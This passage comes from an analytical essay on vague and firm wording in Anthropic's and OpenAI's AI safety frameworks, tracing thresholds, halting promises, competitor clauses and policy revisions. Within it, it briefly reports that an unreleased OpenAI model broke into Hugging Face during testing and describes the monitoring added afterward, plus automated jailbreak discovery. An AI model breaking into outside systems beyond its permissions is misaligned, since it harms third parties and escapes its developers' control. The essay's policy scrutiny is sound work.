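The first term is what the sender earns from a higher guess. The second is the sender's discomfort at misleading the receiver, and γ is the value of deniability, which a sender loses by telling an outright lie. With invented values of 18 for α, 1 for β and 57 for the truth, the most profitable lie is 66, which is worth 81 more than the truth before subtracting γ. A sender who values deniability at more than 81 will therefore say 57 if only exact numbers are available.

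The sender could instead say "between 57 and 75". This range includes the truth, so the sender keeps γ, but its midpoint is 66. If receivers' guesses spread evenly across the range, this message is worth 54 more to the sender than the honest number. Anything that raises the penalty for lying, such as a fine for false statements, can then push a speaker from a precise lie to a vague but true statement.

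In the second experiment, 145 social scientists described the results of real policy studies to 66 policymakers. They chose words 13% of the time when they gained from accuracy and 41% when they gained from making the effect seem large. Those with a motive to persuade also chose words more often when the true effect was small, while the others showed no such pattern. This link between vagueness and weak results is stronger evidence of strategy than vagueness alone.

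How much a reader can infer from a vague message depends on whether the writer could have been precise. If half the researchers wanted to persuade and half wanted to inform, then at the rates in the experiment about three in four verbal messages would come from persuaders. But these researchers all had a number they could have sent, and the drafters of a safety framework often don't. If drafters were also evenly split, and honest ones wrote vaguely 80% of the time and strategic ones 90%, only 53% of vague texts would come from strategic drafters.

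Receivers were not suspicious enough. When senders gained from persuading them, receivers' guesses missed the truth by an average of 26 percentage points if the message used words and 13 if it used numbers. Telling receivers what the sender stood to gain helped little, since 79% of the persuasive effect remained. Policymakers, who did not know the researchers' incentives, predicted effects 22% larger when the researcher had a motive to persuade.

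### Vagueness that helps the audience

People also speak vaguely when they have nothing to hide. Yu and Thompson, in *Adaptive use of vagueness to coordinate joint action*, asked participants to choose between specific and vague plans for working together. "You take the bedrooms, I'll do the kitchen" is usually more helpful than "Let's share the load", but in a house with twelve bedrooms it would leave one person with most of the work. Participants chose vague plans selectively, when staying flexible was better than committing to a bad plan. A developer that expects its tests to be out of date within a year could defend a loosely worded threshold on the same grounds.

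Vagueness can even help because people interpret it differently. *Vagueness, Ambiguity, and the Cost of Mutual Understanding* describes an experiment in which people were vague more often when it helped the group. If a radio station recommends one road around a traffic jam, every driver may take it and create another jam, whereas "try to avoid the centre" sends them in different directions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing Eisenberg's productive diversity. As with the New Zealand science funder, the benefit depends on readers being able to act on their own interpretations.

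### From a single message to a corporate policy

A motive to persuade made people vaguer in these experiments, and it probably does the same to companies. The effect was similar in size among online participants and professional researchers. Companies have far more at stake than the small bonuses in the experiments, but they also have lawyers, several drafters and a reputation to protect, any of which could change the result.

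The findings on readers apply less easily to safety frameworks. Most participants were lay people who read a short message alone and answered straight away. A framework stays online for months, and a journalist or a rival can point out its second meaning to everyone else. Specialists may also notice discretionary wording that a student would miss. The policymakers' errors are a reason for caution about this, but the policymakers were judging a single unfamiliar result, not a document they had time to study.

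Koniak and Cwalina used an unknown politician, and they suggest that ambiguity might work better for a famous one with a strong image. That would fit Eisenberg's claim that ambiguity amplifies existing opinions. Neither Polish experiment varied how much readers trusted the speaker beforehand.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they didn't track reactions over time. The Polish participants never learned what the politician did in parliament, and no participant saw a company keep or break a promise. The experiments therefore measured the effects of ambiguity during the period when Eisenberg's theory expects it to work best. A better test would give some readers a policy that says the company "may consider" a pause and others a policy with a firm rule, then tell both groups that the company had launched a dangerous model anyway. Researchers could measure trust before and after the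 news, and ask whether readers accepted the company's claim that it had never promised to stop.

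## What the texts of the safety frameworks show

A vague message is better evidence of strategy when the writer could have been precise. In the experiments by Thaler and colleagues, every sender knew an exact number, but outsiders rarely know what information the drafters of a safety framework had. Other companies' frameworks offer a rough check, because if one developer has written an exact rule about something, its competitors probably could have too.

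### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, writing for the research group SaferAI, compared the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria that they based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria include whether a company has a dedicated executive for risk and whether it involves internal auditors. The researchers scored each company on each criterion as a percentage, gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, and calculated a weighted total for each company.

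Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues call this score the "peer ceiling".

The standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that a third of its policy is clear. The study first appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the score may not apply to the current text.

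| Part of the framework | What it should cover | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, what outsiders learn | 75% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring of how well they work | 54% | 21% |
| Risk identification | Known dangers, and a way to find new ones | 47% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 39% | 17% |

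Honest uncertainty explains the peer ceilings fairly well. The ceiling is highest for governance, where companies can borrow from other industries, and lowest for risk analysis, where researchers are still developing the methods. Stelling and colleagues also suggest this interpretation.

The median company scores 20% on governance and 17% on risk analysis. If companies were unspecific only where the science was missing, the governance score would be much higher than the risk analysis score, because a company doesn't need a better test for biological weapons to write down who can overrule the chief executive.

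A low score can also mean that a framework doesn't mention the topic, though. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. A framework that never mentions an auditor is incomplete, but few readers will think it promises an audit. The governance gap may therefore reflect reluctance or neglect more than ambiguity.

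The findings on risk tolerance concern wording more directly. A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. A hypothetical example is a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining one, and their thresholds often depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

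A company has a risk tolerance whether or not it writes one down, because at some point it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Without a written figure, outsiders have to infer the tolerance from what the company launches and can't easily tell if it changes, which gives leaders room to reinterpret the policy.

Uncertainty only partly explains this. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is very hard, but choosing the highest acceptable chance is a decision about values, which no experiment can settle. Developers also have an obvious reason to avoid choosing, because any published number of acceptable deaths would appal somebody, and a number low enough to reassure everyone might rule out the next model.

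Stelling and colleagues also found discretion at other important points. It is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it, and companies tend to promise to "develop" safeguards instead of specifying them. They conclude that the frameworks may work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account. A regulator can't verify whether a company has acted "as appropriate" or assess a safeguard that the company hasn't yet specified.

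This suggests that some of the ambiguity may be unintentional. An employee who wonders what "appropriate" means can ask the colleague who wrote it, so a text for internal use can be loosely worded. When the company publishes the same text, outsiders have to guess. This explanation becomes less convincing the longer the company keeps publishing the text after complaints.

### Does OpenAI's framework demand anything?

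*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger criticism. It uses affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what objects let people do. A locked door refuses entry, a "staff only" sign requests that people stay out, and an open door allows them in. The paper applies the same scale to OpenAI's provisions, from the weakest, "allows", through "encourages" and "requests" to the strongest, "demands", which people can't work around.

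One analysis of OpenAI's framework found no demands in it. According to that analysis, the framework requests the evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, encourages the company to deploy models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones.

The first finding is weaker than it sounds, because it rests partly on the point that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, a contract or a criminal code doesn't require anything either. Even a promise by OpenAI never to release another model would fail this test, so the test can't distinguish a strict policy from a lax one.

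Coggins and colleagues also do not show that OpenAI encourages "Medium" deployments. Their textual evidence is a note in which OpenAI says it dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because it had not used them in practice. On their own scale, that looks more like "allows" than "encourages". Their phrase "small minority" of risks comes from comparing OpenAI's framework with the 24 categories in MIT's AI risk repository, which include toxic content and environmental harm. The framework covers few of these, but OpenAI openly limits it to severe harms and lists five criteria for choosing them.

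The finding about the chief executive is much better supported, because it depends on what OpenAI wrote. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, can "approve or reject" those recommendations. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A board committee oversees these decisions.

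Since Coggins and colleagues wrote, California's law has introduced fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a published framework. But the Preparedness Framework allows the chief executive to reject the group's advice, so it's hard to see how doing that alone would violate the framework.

### Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to apply their frameworks to difficult cases in 2026, so their texts are especially useful to read closely. Each company has written both exact and loose provisions on the same subjects, sometimes in the same paragraph.

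Anthropic is most exact about when AI has begun to automate AI research. This threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its pace.

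The conditions around this number are looser. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling, and it must be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. The word "expect" was decisive in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing for investors in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall progress. A day earlier, in its report on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

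Even without the word "expect", applying the threshold would have required judgement. METR, which saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, calculated that the figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, people argue about the measurements instead of the definition.

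The word "expect" gives Anthropic a lot of freedom, because outsiders can't see enough of its forecasts to check them. But the company used that freedom to declare the threshold met before its current models had clearly met it. A company looking for deniability wouldn't normally do that. Legal caution explains it better, because a company selling shares can get into trouble for leaving out a risk.

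The announcement also exposed an ambiguity unrelated to measurement. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. But the pace of progress describes the company's research, and the forecast concerned models that don't exist yet, so the policy could be read either way on whether any current model now counts as highly capable. Anthropic could settle this in a sentence without any new science, but according to Zinner it was still "evaluating the implications".

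OpenAI also mixes exact numbers with judgement. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by cutting the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and sustaining this for several months. OpenAI sets cutoff scores for its automated tests in advance, but a model that exceeds one has not automatically crossed the threshold, because the decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

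Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to leave room for judgement here. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

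### Deciding which safeguards are good enough

Some of Anthropic's most exact provisions on safeguards are goals. One was to have, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety filters. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

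That goal has a date, a comparison and a result, but Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. An exact sentence can therefore bind a company less than a vague one. Anthropic recommends a much looser standard for the whole industry, which is that developers should make a "strong argument" that their users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and it would prefer third parties to judge.

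OpenAI sets precise reporting requirements but a vague standard for safeguards. Before it launches a model above the High threshold, staff must report how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, and how well they work. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't define how small that risk has to be.

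OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what that phrase means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, objected that the sections on safeguards mostly lack any level of assurance. Both are right in a way, because OpenAI requires a target for each safeguard's effectiveness but doesn't commit to how high it must be.

OpenAI wrote a much tighter rule after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing in 2026. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what it could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring samples every token (a small piece of text that a model produces), is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes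 and adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI requires this monitoring for one type of training on all models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

This supports honest uncertainty as an explanation, since OpenAI became precise once it knew what it needed. However, OpenAI already knew about oversight of a model's actions in April 2025, when it listed this as a possible safeguard without committing to use it on any particular model.

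### Deciding when to stop

OpenAI's rule on halting is surprisingly firm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold before OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, the company must "halt further development".

The scope of the halt is ambiguous because "development" could mean training that one model or all work on models of similar strength. OpenAI also doesn't say whether suspecting that a model is Critical is enough to trigger the halt. The halt lasts until the company has "specified" the safeguards, which could just mean writing them down, although a separate provision requires adequate safeguards during development.

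Astra was OpenAI's first chance to apply the rule. When the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities on 7 August, it paused work and slowed the model down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). By 18 August it had paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. But the new monitoring had covered Astra's use of tools since 7 August, so the company was evidently still running the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release.

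The sentence requiring a halt to development can plausibly be read in two ways. An employee who expected all work on Astra to stop would say that OpenAI did not halt development. An investor could reply that OpenAI slowed down while it worked out the safeguards, and that the rule requires a halt only until the company has specified them.

Scientific uncertainty can't explain this ambiguity, because OpenAI could have defined "development" in April 2025 without knowing anything about Astra. But neglect explains it about as well as strategy does. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, so the drafters may have treated the rule as a placeholder. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it already suspected that a model had reached that level.

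Anthropic has moved from a firm promise to an openly conditional one. In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept risks below "acceptable levels". Employees could read that as a promise to stop, while investors could assume that the company would decide what was acceptable. In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations and says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

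The older sentence was better if the aim was to please everyone, but Anthropic dropped it, arguing that no single company can control the overall risk. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models in late November. An outsider could not have predicted this from the policy. In an essay that month, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so the company clearly distinguishes holding back a launch from stopping development, though its policy often mentions the two together.

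### Deciding what to do when a rival goes ahead

If a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to weaken its own safeguards on several conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk, and publicly admit that it is making the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to show this.

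Public admission is an exact condition that outsiders can check, but the other conditions are weaker. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and the competitor at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective. If a third company then released a similar model with safeguards at 20, both could drop to 21 under the same rule. Each could argue that it added little risk because the third company had already made the world so dangerous. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across companies in this way.

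OpenAI also mentions competitors in a less conspicuous provision. When the Safety Advisory Group makes an ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. This provision doesn't repeat the condition about public admission. One reader could conclude that a competitor's behaviour can lower OpenAI's standards only after a public admission, and another could conclude that it can influence any routine decision. OpenAI could easily have added a sentence explaining how the two provisions fit together.

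Anthropic's appendix on competitors makes promises for three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
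| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's commitments leave out the situation that worries people most, in which a competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards. Anthropic explains in the introduction why it won't make an unconditional promise. It also sets some exact procedures. For example, if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report, instead of just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

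The promises Anthropic does make depend on loose conditions. Anthropic doesn't define "soon" and admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Part of this uncertainty is real, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. But Anthropic could still have written "within six months" and estimated as best it could.

### Where the loose wording falls

The table lists the answers to two questions about each of the main examples. A yes to the first fits Eisenberg's theory, and a yes to the second fits honest uncertainty. The answers are judgements, and a reasonable person might answer one or two differently.

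| Loose wording | Would a clearer rule disappoint an audience? | Would it need missing science? |
|---|---|---|
| How hard to push a model during tests (Anthropic) | Hardly | Yes |
| "Holistic judgment" about thresholds (OpenAI) | Somewhat | Yes |
| "Observe or expect" a doubling (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk (OpenAI) | Yes | Partly |
| What "halt further development" covers (OpenAI) | Yes | No |
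| Whether a forecast makes a current model "highly capable" (Anthropic) | Possibly | No |
| What "soon" means for competitors (Anthropic) | Yes | No |
| When competitors' conduct can lower standards (OpenAI) | Yes | No |

The testing example is the clearest evidence that vague wording can reflect honest uncertainty. Anthropic's first policy specified that testers should use 1% of computing power to bring out everything a model can do, a figure few investors or employees would argue about. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a general requirement, explaining that specific methods go out of date. The change was also convenient, because Anthropic had found that some of its tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

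When a precise wording would be both hard to write and awkward to publish, the text can't show whether a company was vague by choice or because it couldn't be more specific. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's framework is a typical case. Nobody can measure exactly how well a safeguard will work against a determined attacker, and OpenAI would not want to publish the number of expected deaths it considers acceptable.

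The last four examples fit Eisenberg's theory better, because the companies could have been clearer without doing any research. But people inside a company may disagree about halting and competition for the same reasons as outsiders, so compromise among drafters would also produce loose wording in much the same places. Some of the loose wording may also be accidental. The problem with "highly capable" looks like a side effect of combining a threshold for the whole company's progress with rules about individual models.

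### Clear escape clauses

A search for loose wording on controversial subjects will always find some, so a fair test also requires looking for controversial subjects on which the companies are clear. OpenAI, for example, states that its leadership can reject the safety group's advice. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to its industry recommendations on its own, that its roadmap goals are not hard commitments, and that it won't necessarily delay a model because a competitor has a better safeguard.

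These clauses state openly that the companies keep discretion, which disappoints people who want firm promises. A drafter who wanted employees to see a promise and investors to see flexibility would have kept these points vague, so the clauses count against the theory of strategic ambiguity. They fit legal caution well, because a company that may have to pay for breaking its promises has good reason to be explicit about what it hasn't promised.

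OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose the disappointing parts early in their frameworks. OpenAI mentions on the third page that its leadership can reject advice, and Anthropic refuses in its introduction to commit unilaterally. A defender of the theory could argue that clear clauses only inform people who read them. A job candidate, for example, might stop at the first page of OpenAI's framework, which promises not to deploy very capable models until the company has built safeguards. This is a fair point about readers, but it is weak evidence of what the drafters intended.

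Some escape clauses clearly state what a company may do but are vague about when it may do it. OpenAI explicitly reserves the right to lower its safeguards after a competitor's release, but people could disagree about whether it had "rigorously" confirmed the facts. The permission gives the company open discretion, and the vague condition could also give it deniability. Counting escape clauses would not separate these two effects.

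### What a close reading leaves open

Eisenberg defines ambiguity in terms of what the source meant and what the receiver understood, and a published text shows neither. The phrase "halt further development" can be read in two ways, but perhaps every employee and investor at OpenAI understood it in the same way, in which case it was clear to them. A phrase can also seem clear and later prove ambiguous. Anthropic's line about compressing two years of progress into one looked exact until readers pointed out its second meaning.

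Scoring the frameworks doesn't solve this problem. Stelling and colleagues assessed them against what a risk manager would want to find, and Coggins and colleagues assessed what a framework's provisions permit. Neither group asked an investor, an engineer or a regulator what OpenAI would have to do if a model like Astra appeared. The finished document also doesn't show whether a drafter suggested defining "development", or why the term is undefined.

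## What drafters say and how the policies were revised

Earlier versions of a safety framework can show how its wording developed, and occasionally a drafter explains a change. Anthropic offers the most evidence of both kinds. It has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and the person who led the largest revision has written about it at length.

### How Anthropic's promise to halt changed

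In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund compare versions of this policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. They quote a very narrow exception in the original, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

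In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, which had applied only when a bad actor was close to causing a disaster. The company could now lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also press the US government to regulate.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about halting | When the promise did not apply |
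|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready | In an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | If a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | The same | The same |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | To delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards | In any other situation |
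| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, with a reminder that it may pause at other times too | In any other situation |

In 2024, Anthropic widened an exception in a footnote, where few readers would have noticed the change. In the changelog, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still includes, the company assured readers that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its list of the most notable changes covers testing, thresholds and security, but not the wider exception.

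Anthropic also loosened some of the conditions that would trigger the promise. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. From 2024, that ability only required more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic justified the change on technical grounds, saying the level of ability it had first chosen no longer seemed dangerous enough to require those safeguards.

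For more than two years, the central promise stayed firm while the conditions around it became looser. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with that promise. This combination of a firm promise and looser conditions fits Eisenberg's theory better than anything else in the revision history. A recruit who read the summary would have seen the promise without the exception that an investor's lawyer would have found in the footnotes. But Anthropic published the footnote, and many contracts and policies put their exceptions in the small print without intending to mislead.

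### Why Anthropic says it gave up the promise

Anthropic's main reason for changing the promise is what its rivals might do. It argues that if a careful company stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic made the change as a precaution, and acknowledges in the current policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

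Slow government action made the problem worse. Anthropic had hoped governments would be helping to provide safeguards beyond any single company's reach by the time its models needed them. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which concluded that a company can't currently protect its models from theft by the most capable state attackers.

The company also blames the "zone of ambiguity" in its test results. It had expected a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but uncertain results made a weak public case. This reason can't justify the change on its own, because in May 2025 Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had passed the threshold for biological weapons and added the safeguards anyway, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Caution was practical then, but at the higher levels it might have meant stopping.

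Anthropic organized its early policies around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are numbered sets of safeguards, and says it intentionally left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" until it knew more. Readers could see the gap, so this was honest uncertainty rather than ambiguity. But in 2026 the company could have defined the missing safeguards to be easy to meet and then announced that it had kept its promise. Anthropic writes that it considered this and decided it would undermine the spirit of the policy. If that is true, it turned down a very good opportunity to reinterpret the text.

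Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic might have fallen behind if it had kept the promise and honoured it, and would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk if it had kept the promise and used the exception. They think an honest statement of the company's limits is better than a commitment it wouldn't follow.

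They also note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them only if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might sometimes require the same thing, but when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, only the old rule favours caution.

Williams and Freund largely accept that rivals' conduct is a constraint, but it doesn't explain everything Anthropic left out of its policy. The company could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have been much of a burden, whatever other developers did. They add that a company should campaign harder for regulation if it thinks nothing else can solve the problem.

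### "Binding ourselves to the mast"

Williams and Freund say Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. On the day of the release, he published a long personal account, stressing that the views were his own.

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic was always able to revise its policy, and always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Yet he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and would pause on its own, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens but couldn't free himself to steer towards them.

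The first part of this account is not quite right. According to Williams and Freund's comparison, the 2023 exception covered a reckless bad actor and an imminent catastrophe, a much narrower case than other companies failing to adopt similar policies. Karnofsky's description fits the 2024 version much better. Someone who joined Anthropic in late 2023 was right to read the policy as a commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't.

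The power to revise a policy doesn't make its wording ambiguous either. Suppose a shop puts up a sign promising never to charge for delivery. Everyone knows the manager can take the sign down, but customers who paid for a membership because of it would still feel cheated if he did. Readers of Anthropic's policy mostly agreed about what it required but disagreed about how hard the company would try to keep it.

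This ambiguity counts as deliberate if someone in charge of the text knew about both readings and kept the wording partly because they were useful.

The firm reading was useful. Karnofsky admits that the prospect of having to stop training motivates staff more than embarrassment or a poor performance review, and Amodei has described recruits who joined because of the company's responsible practices. But Karnofsky considered the firm reading harmful too, and in February 2025 he began pushing to change the policy. He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. METR proposed in 2023 that a company using an exception should openly tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, which would have left the company little deniability.

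There is stronger evidence that Anthropic tolerated a misreading. It issued two new versions in the three months after Karnofsky started pushing, and in the second it amended a footnote about security but left the public commitment in the opening sentence. It could have added a line there explaining that the promise depended on its rivals, as it did nine months later. Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Some outsiders remember employees describing the policy as binding.

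It is also possible that nobody misread the promise. Its drafters may have meant it in 2023, and the company may have changed its mind once it saw what keeping it would require. Karnofsky has a reason to prefer his version, because a promise that was always conditional sounds better than a broken one. The answer probably depends on the year. Most plausibly, the promise was fairly firm in 2023 and weaker in 2024, though the 2024 summary still sounded firm, and by 2025 the company was leaving in place an impression that at least one senior person considered wrong.

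Karnofsky describes a clearer case of ambiguity inside Anthropic. Staff were working towards the ASL-3 security standard without agreeing on what it meant. Some thought it should stop even a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing a model, while others were aiming for much less. They still worked together, much like the staff at BizEd. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and it activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month. The disagreement lasted until the company needed an answer, and it wrote the easier one into the standard. Nothing suggests that anyone had planned the confusion.

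He also explains some of the loose wording in the current policy. Anthropic knows so little about its rivals' models that a precise commitment about competitors might force it to take an expensive step nobody thinks is sensible. He describes these commitments as signals of intention and expects them to do little good or harm. The threshold for outside review is high partly because the drafters ran out of time to refine it, which outsiders looking for a strategy could easily overlook.

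### The pressure to say that nothing has happened

Karnofsky writes that under the old policy there was enormous pressure to find that models had not reached the higher thresholds, because finding that they had could have forced Anthropic to stop. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A firm promise to halt can make a company interpret its thresholds more loosely.

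Later events are consistent with this. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. The measure it used was much like the one for the highest research threshold in its old policy. By Karnofsky's account, the same announcement a year earlier would have required a pause or slowdown. The announcement no longer required either, and Anthropic made it despite debatable evidence. But legal caution could also explain the announcement, so this single case can't show that weaker consequences make developers more honest.

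### Dated goals in place of a promise

Critics objected that Anthropic had replaced firm commitments with flexible goals. The company's defenders can point to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects, most of which have a target date. In the old policy, Anthropic promised ASL-4 safeguards without defining them, so nobody could have checked its progress. Anthropic (2026) logs every change to the Roadmap, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording, so readers can see how the goals turned out.

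| Goal | Original target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had begun two |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, but Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
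| Check that training follows Claude's constitution, a public statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired in October |
| Beat outside bug hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic gave its automated system the same eight questions it had used in its bug bounties, and tried each against three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while people took weeks or months. Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself, but the numbers are specific enough for someone to dispute.

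The constitution goal went less well. In July Anthropic changed the deadline for publishing updates from 90 days after a relevant internal change to 90 days after it deployed a model trained on the new text. It called this a clarification, though the change could give it much more time. In October, after the target date, it admitted that it had tested its arguments about the model's behaviour less thoroughly than it had intended, and retired the goal. It had also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed. Anthropic could have left all this out to protect its reputation.

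Some of the goals are easy to meet. One is for Anthropic to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on how governments could control the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it has not published one.

None of these goals specifies when Anthropic should hold back a model. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company now has almost no meaningful commitments about releases, and the Roadmap doesn't address that complaint. The Roadmap is better evidence about intent, because drafters who wanted to keep every reading open would not have published target dates and a log of the ones they missed.

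### What OpenAI meant by "open"

Karnofsky was explaining himself to the public after the event. A private message from the time is usually better evidence, and one such message discusses OpenAI's name. On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after the company began, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed another co-founder, Elon Musk. Sutskever worried that if OpenAI shared everything, an unscrupulous person with enough computing power could use its work to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

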